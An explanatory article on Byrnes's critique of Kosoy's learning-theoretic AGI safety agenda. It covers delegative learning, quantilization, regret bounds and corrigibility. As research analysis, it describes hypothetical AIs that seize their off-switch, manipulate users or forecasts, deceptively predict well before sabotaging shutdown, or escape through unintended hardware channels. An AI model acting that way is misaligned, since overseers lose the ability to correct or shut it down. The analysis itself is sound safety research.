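# Steven Byrnes's Response to Vanessa Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic Approach to AGI Safety

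## The 2021 post and the two research approaches it compares

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. AGI safety researchers study how people could build such a system without losing control of it. Steven Byrnes and Vanessa Kosoy both work on the technical side of this problem, but from very different starting points. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), Byrnes explains Kosoy's programme to readers with little mathematics, then argues that it may be missing something important. He published the post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and on its companion site LessWrong, whose *Infra-Bayesianism* index dates it 30 September 2021.

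Byrnes, a physicist by training, studies what the human brain's algorithms imply about AGI. He works on the assumption that AGI may use learning algorithms similar to the brain's, a scenario he calls brain-like AGI. He was already blogging about AGI safety as a hobby in 2019 (*My AGI safety research*, 2025), and the Astera Institute has supported his research since August 2022. His best-known work is a fifteen-post series from 2022. Its main theme, he writes in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, is that the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) that nobody has yet invented for machines, and that the hypothalamus and brainstem supply most of the reward signal.

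Kosoy told Petillo in an interview that she has a degree in mathematics and had a long career in software, mostly in computer vision. When Filan (2021) had her on his podcast that March, she was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field. Her programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents from which researchers could prove safety guarantees. Kosoy now leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. CORAL consists of Kosoy and Alex Appel. Kosoy writes in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that its purpose includes proving that methods for aligning AI work under clearly stated assumptions.

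Byrnes labels the post "Confidence level: Low" and tells readers to trust Kosoy's instincts over his own. He discussed the text with her before publishing it and includes her replies next to the passages they answer. In places he keeps his original wording and puts her correction underneath. The discussion continues in the comments.

Byrnes opens with problems he thinks lie on the critical path to safe AGI. One is wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal. Another is the ontological crisis, in which an AI's picture of the world changes so much that goals defined in terms of the old picture lose their meaning. He expects that researchers will have to discuss such problems by name and find a specific solution to each. Kosoy seemed to him to disagree, and he wanted to know why, and whether his own work was a waste of time.

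Kosoy replies to the question, "Actually I don't think I disagree?" She dislikes the name "ontological crisis" because she thinks it presupposes a framing that may not help. But she does think it important to understand how an agent can have goals about things it cannot observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria, a number that never appears in its sensory data. She leaves open whether a proof of safety would have to deal with this problem explicitly, and most of the later argument depends on that question.

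### Algorithms first or desiderata first

Byrnes first tries to locate the disagreement by contrasting two research strategies. In the "algorithms-first" strategy, a researcher picks an algorithm that could plausibly scale up to AGI, works out how it might fail, and looks for ways to make it safe. Byrnes places himself in this group. He studies the human brain's algorithm, or more exactly the several learning and inference algorithms centred on the neocortex. (He leaves out parts of the brain he considers irrelevant to AGI, such as the brainstem circuits that regulate heart rate.) He also includes everyone who works on the safety of present-day neural networks and their likely descendants. With some hesitation, he adds older work by researchers who treat AGI as a rational agent with a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and ask what that function should contain.

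Byrnes describes Kosoy as a "desiderata-first" researcher, who starts by writing down desiderata and then searches for algorithms that provably satisfy them. A desideratum here is a precisely stated property such that any algorithm with the property would be safe. The proofs Kosoy has in mind are performance guarantees, which show that an algorithm will score close to the best achievable score on some objective. Byrnes uses an example he calls stupid and unrealistic to show how this can turn into a safety guarantee. If the objective is "don't kill anyone", then a proof that the AI scores well on it is also a proof that the AI will not kill many people. The example leaves out the difficulty of choosing the objective, but much of that difficulty is present in Kosoy's own candidate, a protocol for an AI that should do no worse than its user would alone.

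Later in the same post, Byrnes withdraws most of the contrast. Someone who starts with an algorithm and proves that it has a desirable property can call that property a desideratum, and so end up with what Kosoy wanted. Someone who starts with desiderata will in practice keep particular algorithms and failures in mind, because otherwise they couldn't tell which desiderata are strong enough to ensure safety and weak enough for a real algorithm to meet. The two strategies look to him more like two ways of brainstorming. He comes to think the important difference is whether the eventual proofs would address failures such as wireheading explicitly or rule them out indirectly, and he doubts the indirect route can work.

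The retraction seems logically right, but the starting point still affects what each researcher can do while nobody knows which algorithm will lead to AGI. Byrnes's response to that uncertainty is that different people should prepare for different classes of algorithm, and far fewer people are preparing for brain-like AGI than for large language models. He also guesses that the training methods behind language models will level off short of AGI, though he granted at the end of 2025 that they had not done so yet. Kosoy told Petillo that today's algorithms may not be the ones that bring about AGI, so the theory should cover agents in general. If Byrnes has guessed wrong about the algorithm, much of his work loses its use. The risk for Kosoy is that a theory general enough to cover every agent may yield too few results about the one that someone builds.

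Byrnes says that he and Kosoy are trying to solve the same technical problem, which some researchers call "single-single alignment", or getting one AI to do what one person or group wants of it. He shares Kosoy's hope for theorems ("I want the same thing!"), although he expects proofs to be very hard to get and says he might not get them. He also thinks she should "absolutely carry on" with her work. Nobody, including Byrnes, has a plan that will definitely produce safe AGI, so he doesn't think people should abandon a plan just because it will probably fail.

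### Kosoy's case for a theory of agents

Byrnes spends more of his post on how Kosoy's programme works than on the reasons for pursuing it. Kosoy gave her reasons at length in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview whose draft Byrnes helped to review. She wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She uses "agent" to mean a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make and carry out plans towards its goals, which includes humans and would include aliens.

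Her first reason is that a theory lets researchers build models in which they can prove that a given AI design is aligned or unaligned, or at least state a well-supported conjecture. Such a proof applies to the real system only if the model's assumptions hold, but Kosoy thinks having to check those assumptions is much better than relying on a chain of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or rest on an unstated assumption. She compares it to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is their birthday. Checking the assumptions against the actual machine would be a separate job that might require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

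Kosoy argues that experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory it is very hard to know how their results carry over to new domains, larger scales or different algorithms. This matters more in AGI safety than in most engineering, since the systems of greatest concern are more capable than any that researchers could have tested beforehand. She thinks theory and data together can support extrapolation even where the theory alone makes no numerical predictions. She adds that a theory also improves informal thinking. For example, an engineer who understands heat, work and entropy will reason better about engines even without calculating anything.

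Kosoy argues that the theory should be about agents, even though many AI systems are not agents, because both the danger and her hoped-for remedy involve them. She fears catastrophes caused by AIs that plan in pursuit of unaligned goals, and she hopes to defend against them with an AI that plans equally well in pursuit of aligned goals. She told Petillo that an algorithm that does nothing is perfectly safe but useless against somebody else's dangerous AI.

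From this she draws a dilemma that explains why her agenda is so broad. If an AI lacks some aspect of intelligent agency that researchers do not understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity. If it has that aspect, it has it for reasons nobody can explain and is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and one unexplained feature is enough to miss it. The argument depends on both claims, so a reader can resist it by holding that humanity could get by with AIs short of full agency, or that alignment is a broader target than Kosoy believes.

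Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, is not central to Kosoy's agenda because nobody yet has a good mathematical account of why it works. She hopes that someone will find one and that she can then fit it into her theory. She also wants the theory to describe humans, since an AI meant to learn human values needs some formal notion of what it means for a human to have them.

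### Regret, priors and traps

The guarantees that Kosoy seeks come from learning theory, the mathematics of how much data and computation a learner needs. The central quantity is *regret*, the gap between an algorithm's score and the best achievable score. Suppose an algorithm must press one of two buttons in each of 1,000 rounds. Button A gives 0.6 points on average and button B gives 0.5, but the algorithm starts without this information. Always pressing A would earn 600 points on average. If the algorithm presses B 100 times while learning which button is better, it earns 900 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.5 = 590 points on average, so its regret is 10.

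A *regret bound* is a proved upper limit on regret. Suppose someone proves that an algorithm's regret after *T* rounds is at most √*T*. Then it loses at most about 32 points in 1,000 rounds and 1,000 points in a million, so its maximum average loss per round falls from about 0.03 points to 0.001. An algorithm that always chose at random would lose 0.05 points per round, so its regret would grow in proportion to *T*. A bound that grows more slowly than *T* therefore shows that the algorithm learns. Kosoy all but defines learning this way, treating an agent as having learned a fact when it behaves as well as it could if it knew that fact.

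Regret bounds bear on safety only through the choice of objective. Byrnes points out that many people prove them with no interest in catastrophic risk, and Kosoy herself regards such research as equally relevant to making AI more capable.

A *prior* is the set of hypotheses a learner starts with and the weight it gives each. With the two buttons, the learner might start with a weight of 0.5 on each of "A pays more" and "B pays more", and update the weights by Bayes' rule after each press. If each press pays either one point or nothing, one payment from A raises the weight on "A pays more" from 0.5 to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55. Regret is then how much less the learner earns than an agent that believed the true hypothesis from the start.

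Byrnes objected that most reinforcement learning algorithms do nothing like this. Kosoy replied that she wants an algorithm to satisfy a bound on average regret over a prior, and makes no strong claim about how it works internally. In the comments she went further, saying that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must satisfy such a bound for some natural prior, in the limit where the agent gives great weight to the distant future. She thinks this holds for deep learning too, although nobody can yet describe the right prior.

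*Realizability* is the assumption that the true description of the world is among the learner's hypotheses. If so, the learner gathers evidence for the true hypothesis and comes to rely on it. But if, for instance, A pays well only on odd-numbered rounds and no hypothesis allows for that, the usual guarantees no longer apply, though some weaker results do. The assumption must be false for an AI in the real world because, as Byrnes notes, a full description of the universe would have to include the computer on which the AI is running. Kosoy adds that when two agents model each other, with Alice simulating Bob simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. Her answer is infra-Bayesianism, a theory she developed with Appel, which uses hypotheses that can leave some questions open.

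A *trap* is a state from which an agent can never recover good long-run performance. Kosoy's paper on delegative reinforcement learning, which Byrnes quotes, defines it as a state that, once reached, "forces a linear lower bound on regret". If a third button permanently switched off all rewards, an agent that pressed it would lose 0.6 points in every later round, whatever it did next.

Most known regret bounds assume that there are no traps or let the learner start again after each attempt, because an agent that must find the best option by trying everything will eventually try a fatal one. Kosoy makes this precise with two possible worlds. In one, action A leads to a permanently bad state and action B to a permanently good one; in the other, the reverse is true. The agent's first action is irreversible, and it must choose that action before it has any evidence. No algorithm can do well in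 both worlds, so no regret bound can cover both. In the delegative paper, she obtains a bound despite traps by adding outside knowledge. The AI may delegate any action to a human advisor, and the proof assumes that the advisor never enters a trap.

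## First case: an AI that should do no worse than its user alone

Byrnes works through Hippocratic timeline-driven learning (HTDL), a protocol Kosoy proposed in March 2021, as an example of how a proof about performance could become a proof about safety. In HTDL, an AI helps a person with a difficult task and must not leave them worse off than if they had worked alone. The protocol builds on Kosoy's earlier work on delegation, where an AI learns about a dangerous environment from somebody who already knows how to avoid the danger.

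### Learning from an advisor who avoids traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) illustrates the problem of traps with two environments. Action *a* is safe and action *b* is a trap in the first environment, and the reverse is true in the second. An agent that takes *a* first with probability *p* falls into the trap with probability 1 − *p* in the first environment and *p* in the second. However well it reasons, it therefore loses at least half of the available points on average in at least one of them.

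In tasks such as surgery or flying a spaceship, Kosoy considers it unacceptable for an AI to learn about traps by falling into them, at least where a simulation cannot capture everything that matters. A person who can already do the task knows how to avoid the traps, but much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, so Kosoy has the AI learn it by watching the person.

In this setting, called delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), whenever the AI delegates a round to its human advisor, it sees what the advisor did and what happened next. Kosoy assumes that the advisor is "sane", meaning that the advisor avoids traps and, in every state, takes a long-run optimal action with at least some fixed probability, which may be small. If no action is dangerous, even a person pressing buttons at random can meet this definition, so an AI that always delegated might perform badly forever.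 The AI therefore has to learn to do better than its advisor to achieve a good regret bound.

The AI begins with a finite list of equally weighted hypotheses. Each one describes both how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of time, the AI draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and adopts the best plan for a world in which that hypothesis is true.
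2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on the list. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action in this state, the action might lead to a trap, and the AI delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. After each round, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule and deletes any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold.

In the mirrored environments, the AI has two hypotheses. One is that *a* is safe and the advisor takes *a*, and the other is that *b* is safe and the advisor takes *b*. Suppose the AI draws the first. The second hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take *a*, so the AI delegates. The advisor takes *a*, and the probability of the second hypothesis drops to zero. The AI can then act alone, having solved with one delegation a problem it could not have solved by learning on its own.

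In richer environments the AI needs to make more requests, but the number is still limited, because each delegation yields at least a minimum amount of information about which hypothesis is true and the AI started with limited uncertainty. The deletion threshold lets it take calculated risks instead of deferring to every far-fetched possibility, but it also creates a small chance of deleting the true hypothesis.

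Kosoy states the result in terms of a discount factor *g*, a number just below 1. A reward *n* rounds away counts *g*ⁿ times as much as a reward now, so the AI in effect plans over about 1/(1 − *g*) rounds. She also normalizes regret to lie between 0 and 1. With suitable settings, the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − *g*)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − *g*)^(−1/4). With all constants left out, that gives:

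| 1 − *g* | Rounds in the planning horizon | Normalized regret | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | about 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 100 million | 0.01 | 100 |

The AI with the longer horizon delegates ten times as often in total, but only about once in a million rounds.

However, Kosoy's worst-case regret bound includes the number of hypotheses raised to the power 3/2. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, which turns the 0.01 in the table into 10. Since normalized regret can never exceed 1, a bound of 10 guarantees nothing unless the theorem's unspecified constant is tiny. The proof also covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the AI's settings must suit a planning horizon chosen in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) conceded "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions" when it announced the work in *New paper* (2019). It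 also described results that Kosoy had left out for lack of space. Under certain assumptions, nobody can tamper with the AI's reward or advice channels, and in one variant the AI can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not handle alone.

The DRL agent takes only actions it is fairly confident the human *could* take in the current state. Byrnes first described it as taking only actions it has seen the human take, and Kosoy corrected him in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. An agent limited to what it had seen would have to watch the human in every state. Kosoy's agent can generalize, because one observation may count against a hypothesis about thousands of states.

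Later researchers have tried to do without the list of hypotheses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, showed that in general an algorithm must either query its mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were not catastrophic. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved a regret bound for environments with infinitely many states. Their agent asks for help whenever its situation is too different from those in which it has already asked, assuming that advice for one state carries over to similar ones.

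That result has costs of its own. The agent only approaches its mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's approaches the best possible. Plaut and colleagues also need a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and their bounds weaken quickly as states become more complex. If one number describes a state, the bound on queries over a million rounds is about 32,000, constants again left out. With ten numbers it is over 500,000, so the agent may ask for help more than half the time. (They describe Kosoy's bound as growing with the number of states. Her theorem puts it in terms of the number of hypotheses, as she also told Byrnes.)

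### The Hippocratic principle

The requirement that the advisor never enter a trap is hard to meet when the task is, say, building a defence against hostile AI. Kosoy once suggested judging the advisor's actions by the advisor's own beliefs instead of by the true environment. The AI would then do as well as possible according to those beliefs. This is a weaker guarantee than actually doing well, but the advisor would still see building such an AI as the best available choice.

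The Hippocratic principle of 2021 similarly requires that an AI not make things worse, in expectation and relative to the user's beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. Kosoy motivates it with a user who already has a Hippocratic AI and must choose between running it and continuing to think about other designs. Running it is at least as good as carrying on without it, so the user has no reason not to run it.

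To make this precise, Kosoy considers a range of possible universes, which differ in how the world works, how the user behaves and what the user values. For a given universe, let *H* be the expected value, from the user's point of view, of the situation at time *T* if the user acts alone. Let *A* be the same quantity if the AI is running. In slightly simplified notation, her condition is that for every *T*,

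E[ max(0, *H* − *A*) ] ≤ ε,

where E averages over universes according to the AI's prior and ε is a small number.

Taking the maximum with zero prevents gains in one universe from offsetting losses in another. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the AI would improve matters by 0.3 in the first and worsen them by 0.1 in the second. The user gains 0.1 on average, but the left-hand side is 0.05, so the plan violates the principle if ε is 0.01. The condition must also hold for every *T*, so the comparison between keeping the AI on and turning it off has to be acceptable at any moment, not only at the end.

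An AI that always delegates satisfies the condition trivially, because *H* and *A* are then equal. Kosoy therefore asks the AI to maximize the user's expected utility subject to the condition. She needs at least one useful strategy that meets the condition, and she gives HTDL as an example.

### Getting ahead in short steps

As in DRL, the AI and the user share one set of controls. Byrnes suggests picturing a keyboard that either can type on. A human and a robot cooking together would not fit this setting, because moving a robot arm is a different action from moving a human arm and both would be moving at once.

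The user has a task that will either succeed or fail, and keeps reporting a timeline of the probabilities of success and failure by various future dates if the user carries on without the AI. In Byrnes's example, one entry gives a 0.01% chance of succeeding within the hour, a 0.01% chance of failing, and a 99.98% chance of still being at work. The AI watches and learns what the user tends to do and which actions tend to make the forecast more favorable. It may come to predict both much better than the user can.

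An AI that simply chose whatever leads to the most optimistic forecast would be dangerous, because some actions raise the user's confidence while lowering the true chance of success. In the comments on Kosoy's proposal, Byrnes imagined the user eating a cannabis brownie halfway through the job. Manipulating the user or hacking the channel through which the reports arrive would raise the forecast even more. Kosoy calls all this corruption and counts it as failure at the task. Delegation alone gives no protection, because the user is no longer assumed to always avoid traps. If the user plays Russian roulette once and survives, Byrnes writes, the AI should not treat that as permission to sign them up for it over and over.

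Kosoy limits the danger with quantilization, a method due to Jessica Taylor. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer ranks the options in some baseline distribution and chooses at random from the top fraction, whereas a maximizer takes the best one. If the baseline is human behaviour and the fraction is a tenth, no option can become more than ten times as likely as it was for the human, so the expected harm from whatever the designers forgot to measure rises at most tenfold. In HTDL, the baseline is what the user would do over the next short period, and options are ranked by how good the user's forecast will be at the end of it. Kosoy bounds the chance of corruption by the user's own chance divided by the fraction.

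Byrnes illustrates this with a simple version in which the AI draws five samples of what the user might do in the next hour and picks the most promising one. If the user has a 1% chance of disaster in that hour, the AI's chance is at most 5%, since the probability that at least one of five independent samples is disastrous is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. In the other 95% of cases, the AI probably does something better than the user would have.

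Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much the AI improves the user's chance of later success. The user gets through the hour with probability 0.99 alone and at least 0.95 with the AI. To guarantee that the user does no worse overall, the AI must multiply the chance of later success by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Over ten such hours, the factor compounds to about 1.5. A user whose chance of success after ten safe hours alone would be 20% needs it to be at least 30% with the AI's help. If the chance alone would be 70%, no amount of help can guarantee a gain, since 1.5 times 70% is more than 100%. With the 0.01% risk in Byrnes's sample timeline, the factor after ten hours is only 1.004. The method works well when disaster in the near future is very unlikely, which Kosoy assumes.

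The forecasts have to be timelines because people would mostly want an AI's help with tasks they expect to fail at. The AI's only upper limit on corruption is the user's reported chance of failure, and if that is 90% for the whole task, multiplying it by five gives no limit. Most of the paths that end with the user reporting success might then be corrupt. But someone who expects to fail eventually usually doesn't expect to fail within the hour. So the AI steers for an hour, planning as if it will then hand control back. By that point the user is probably uncorrupted, so a better forecast from them probably reflects a real improvement, and the AI can repeat the process.

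Byrnes's first summary, posted under Kosoy's proposal in March 2021, missed this and described the user as assigning a 99% chance to eventual success. Kosoy told him the summary was about right and explained what the timeline was for. Byrnes's September post describes the user as confident only of not failing soon. He also added a note to the first summary saying it was not entirely right and linking to a better version. Kosoy treats quantilization as proof that some strategy satisfies the principle and still outperforms the user, and expects better strategies to exist.

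### How much the user has to get right

One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the scheme still needs people with convenient properties, such as well-calibrated estimates of success. For example, if the user reports a 1% risk for the next hour and the true risk is 10%, choosing the best of five samples can lead to disaster 41% of the time, even though the AI calculates a risk of at most 5%.

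The commenter understood Kosoy's overall plan as solving the whole problem for idealized humans first and then removing the idealizations, and Kosoy agreed. She makes as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, provided some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them once she has a solution. Her first delegation result required the advisor's most likely action to be the best one. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, she weakened this requirement to the conditions of DRL, and she considers HTDL's assumptions even weaker.

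Each step made progress but also changed the information the AI relies on. In the first setting, only the advisor could see the reward, whereas in DRL the AI sees it directly. HTDL allows the user to blunder into traps but requires the user to forecast those blunders accurately. Those forecasts would be hard to check for the tasks Kosoy has in mind, because nobody has a track record on them.

The AI's model of the user must also be accurate, though Byrnes notes that the proof needs only a limit on the model's error. Such a limit may be hard to get. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) studied a related safeguard that penalizes an AI for straying from a trusted policy. They showed that it becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the trusted policy is replaced by a Bayesian model that predicts it. Quantilization is a different constraint, so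 this result does not automatically apply. But HTDL also uses a learned model, sampling from its predictions of a person, and if that model makes a disastrous action three times too likely, the bound on the risk of disaster triples.

Another commenter worried about actions that people misjudge. Chess programs beat humans partly by playing moves that look bad to humans, and even when humans agree that a move is good, they may often be wrong about why. Kosoy replied that a user can trust a move without understanding it if they know that it came from an exhaustive search of the game tree. In chess, HTDL would repeatedly steer towards positions that the user rates highly but would need luck to reach. She expects it to play well above the user's level but below that of an unconstrained AI, and says this "might be good enough". That is a significant concession, given that she wants aligned AI to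 defend people against unaligned AI, which would not be constrained in this way.

The same commenter suspected that repetition would undo the safety bound. An AI with a distant goal, such as turning off the stars to save energy for later, could pick human-looking actions at every step and still reach that goal. The worry has some basis, since MIRI reported that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and Kosoy had worked on extending the method to sequences of decisions in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*. She answered that HTDL has no such distant goal, because in each manoeuvre the AI aims only at the user's evaluation when that manoeuvre ends. The commenter accepted this and added that it relies heavily on the user's estimates.

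Kosoy said that sampling from the user's behaviour obviously restricts the AI to things the user might do, and that safety requires this restriction. How tight it must be depends on the risk. At a 1% chance of disaster per hour, the bound on the chance of disaster reaches 100% once the AI selects from the top hundredth of the user's options, so the AI can never safely look for a one-in-a-thousand idea.

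### "Good" and "even better" alignment

These limits led Byrnes, in the comments, to distinguish two standards. Under "good alignment", the AI helps a person work faster and better and does nothing more dangerous than the person would have done alone. Under "even better alignment", it tries to fulfil the operator's preferences as they would look after careful synthesis. HTDL is meant to achieve good alignment. Byrnes said he would want to "pop some champagne" for anyone who found a sure path even to that standard, partly because safety researchers could use such AIs to work on even better alignment.

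One reader objected that alignment concerns values, so only the second standard should be called alignment. Byrnes answered that an exact copy of a person would surely count as aligned with that person, and that an AI quantilizing from the person's behaviour falls in roughly the same category. He acknowledged that we should be less confident of this the harder the AI selects, and said that he did not himself accept the quantilization picture. An AI that meets the first standard can also leave in place the risks its user would have faced without it. Byrnes was willing to treat removing those risks as a separate problem, since the world before AGI "has more than its share of safety problems".

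## Second case: an AI that might seize its off-switch

The guarantees behind HTDL concern how well an AI serves its user. Byrnes next asks whether such a guarantee would also determine how an AI treats its own off-switch. An AI is *corrigible* if it does not resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Many safety researchers expect corrigibility to be difficult because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps. Whatever an AI's goal is, it will usually achieve more of it if nobody can turn it off.

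In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes sketches how he thinks Kosoy would deal with this. His sketch amounts to the following argument:

1. The researchers have chosen an objective on which an AI that seized its off-switch would score badly.
2. They have proved a regret bound, so the AI's score will be close to the best achievable.
3. Therefore the AI will not seize its off-switch.

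For a regret bound to guarantee that the AI is unlikely to seize its off-switch, the objective has to penalize the seizure heavily compared with the regret that the bound allows. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the best policy always scores 1, and an AI that seizes the switch can score at most 0.5. If the AI's expected regret is at most 0.01, it seizes the switch with probability at most 0.01/0.5, or 2%. But if seizing the switch lowered the score by only 0.005, the AI could do it every time and still meet the bound.

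Kosoy makes a similar argument about HTDL. To resist an upgrade, the AI would need a plan that stays close to what the user might have done anyway and still ends with a favourable report from the user. She thinks such a plan is quite unlikely to exist.

Byrnes admits that he can't point to any particular flaw in the indirect argument, but it seems to him to get corrigibility too easily. Whenever he thinks about an algorithm that might really reach AGI, he concludes that making it provably corrigible is very hard, so he suspects that the hard part is still there but hidden. Since the conclusion does follow from the premises, any hidden difficulty must lie in writing such an objective or in proving such a bound, and Byrnes concentrates on the bound.

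### What the cryptography analogy supports

Kosoy answered with an analogy to cryptography. Cryptographers prove that if a certain function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, then a certain protocol is secure. They don't have to list every possible attack, because the proof covers all attacks within the assumptions of the model, including ones nobody has thought of. She doesn't consider this too easy, because it takes a lot of hard work and still relies on assumptions that cryptographers can't prove, although they have high confidence in them.

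This is a good answer to the complaint that corrigibility appears from nowhere, because a proof that never mentions off-switches can still rule out seizing them. But the analogy doesn't show that anybody will find such a theorem for a learner capable of AGI, which is what Byrnes doubts. The assumptions may also be harder to trust. Cryptographers can test theirs by repeatedly trying to break them, at little risk, whereas an assumption such as "the user forecasts disasters accurately" might not be seriously tested until the AI is already powerful.

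Kosoy also said she finds the failures on Byrnes's list useful. She often asks how a given approach would handle one of them, to check whether she has accidentally assumed the problem away. So the failures influence which model she tries to prove things about, even if the proof never refers to them.

### Why a proof might have to discuss the failure

Computer science already has many regret bounds, including some of Kosoy's. Byrnes observes that the proofs look like ordinary statistical learning theory and don't cover wireheading, or AIs that behave well until they are strong enough to turn on their overseers. He thinks Kosoy expects more proofs of the same kind as algorithms improve. He suspects instead that if anyone can prove regret bounds for learners capable of AGI, which he considers a big "if", the proofs will have to cover these failures at length.

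He explains why with the example of ontological crises, in which new concepts leave an AI's old goals without meaning. Suppose these crises happen in some class of advanced AIs and lead to bad scores, and the only fix is a feature that controls how the AI's concepts change. Then nobody can prove a good regret bound for the whole class, because the AIs without the feature are counterexamples. At most, someone can prove that AIs with the feature do well, and that proof has to use the feature somewhere.

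The logic is sound, and Kosoy's own work contains an example. Her regret bound for worlds with traps depends on a special feature, delegation to an advisor, and the proof has to deal explicitly with when the AI delegates.

However, a proof can cover a safeguard without listing every failure it prevents. One mathematical condition might prevent wireheading, ontological crises and the seizure of off-switches, just as the difficulty of reversing one function blocks many different attacks in cryptography. Byrnes pictures proofs that address each problem at length, which also assumes that the problems need separate solutions.

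It also requires AGI learners to belong to a class that needs such cures, which no argument about the form of proofs can establish. Byrnes believes they do because of how he expects a capable learner to build its world-model, its learned representation of how the world works.

### A safe objective and an unsafe learner

Byrnes restates his worry using two terms from the alignment literature. A system is *outer aligned* if achieving the objective it is scored on would be safe and wanted. *Inner alignment* applies only to systems that are trying to do something, usually by making plans to bring about particular outcomes. Such a system is inner aligned if it is trying to maximize the objective it is scored on, and inner misaligned if it is trying to do something else.

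Byrnes considers HTDL outer aligned. Its sophisticated part only predicts what the user will do and what the user will later forecast. The right answers become known in hindsight, so training can simply reward accuracy. A simple quantilizing procedure then chooses the action. If the predictions are accurate enough, Byrnes accepts that the whole system is safe, or at least no more dangerous than the user working alone.

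Yet Byrnes wouldn't rely on it, because a learner trained on a safe objective may not pursue that objective. A predictor that had acquired its own goal and wanted to keep running could predict accurately for months, then give a false forecast that leads the quantilizer to block a shutdown. A regret bound strong enough to rule this out would solve the problem. But Byrnes argues that if a class of learners has an inner alignment problem, attempts to prove such a bound will fail until researchers address that problem directly.

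He describes two ways in which a learner could come to have the wrong goal:

- A *mesa-optimizer* is a planner that appears inside a black box during training. Engineers adjust the whole box by gradient descent, a long series of small changes that improve its score, and nobody designs the planner or chooses its goal. It may end up pursuing something that merely went along with high scores. Byrnes compares this to evolution, which "scored" our ancestors on passing on their genes and produced people who use contraceptives.
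- A *steered optimizer* has a planner that humans programmed, but the planner works with a large, unlabelled world-model learned from data. The intended goal isn't in that world-model at first. The programmers have to write code that attaches the goal to the right learned concepts, and the available methods are imperfect. Here the comparison is with learning within one person's life. The brainstem and hypothalamus send reward signals that depend on blood sugar, social status, sex and thousands of other things, while the person may be trying to get out of debt.

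Byrnes usually has steered optimizers in mind, since they correspond to brain-like AGI.

### Malign hypotheses and unintended outputs

Byrnes first wrote that inner misalignment could not occur in Kosoy's framework, because updating the weights on a list of hypotheses is a mechanical process that isn't trying to do anything. Kosoy replied, "Quite the contrary." In her framework, inner misalignment takes the form of malign hypotheses in the prior.

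A hypothesis can be a program complicated enough to contain an agent. Suppose a learner starts with two equally weighted hypotheses that make identical predictions for 1,000 rounds. One is true. The other contains an agent that predicts accurately until round 1,001, then falsely predicts that cutting a wire that leads to the off-switch will help the user. Bayes' rule changes the hypotheses' relative weights only when their predictions differ, so it can't separate the two before then. Afterwards the false hypothesis loses its weight. If the damage is reversible, the learner has lost very little, and an ordinary regret bound can still hold despite the mistake. If cutting the wire is a trap, the false hypothesis loses its weight too late to prevent irreversible damage.

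Kosoy's delegation algorithm offers some protection in this situation. The true hypothesis implies that the advisor would never cut the wire, so while that hypothesis is still on the list, the AI delegates instead of acting. The proof therefore covers one kind of inner misalignment without explicitly addressing it, and Byrnes is suspicious of that sort of indirect result. But the proof applies only when the list of hypotheses is finite and includes the truth, and Byrnes is more worried about how a powerful learner comes up with its hypotheses.

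Byrnes and Kosoy both recognize another gap in the guarantee. Regret bounds cover only what an AI sends through its intended output channel, such as the text on a monitor. A program on a real computer may also have unintended channels. It might exploit a bug in the operating system to send messages over the internet, or manipulate the computer's memory to emit radio signals. If an AI disabled its off-switch through such a channel, the proof would not apply, because the mathematical model contains no such action. Kosoy calls such threats non-Cartesian daemons.

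Her proposed remedy is to run the AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Everything in memory then looks scrambled from outside, and the AI, which doesn't have the key, would struggle to produce a chosen physical effect. This makes the computation enormously less efficient. Byrnes doesn't pursue the problem further because he thinks the intended channel is the harder part. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy suggests a different approach for agents that run programs to learn from them. Most programs have no irreversible harmful side effects, so partly randomizing the exact code that the agent runs each time may make a guarantee possible.

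### Physicalist Superimitation

By 2023, Kosoy had an account of alignment that covered inner misalignment. In this account, an AI is aligned to the extent that it maximizes the expected value of the user's utility function *u* according to the user's beliefs *b*. She calls the part about *u* axiological alignment and regards it as more or less the same as outer alignment. She calls the part about *b* epistemic alignment, which she says implies inner alignment. If the AI's initial beliefs differ too much from the user's, it may settle on a hypothesis that the user would never have endorsed, perhaps one that contains a malign agent.

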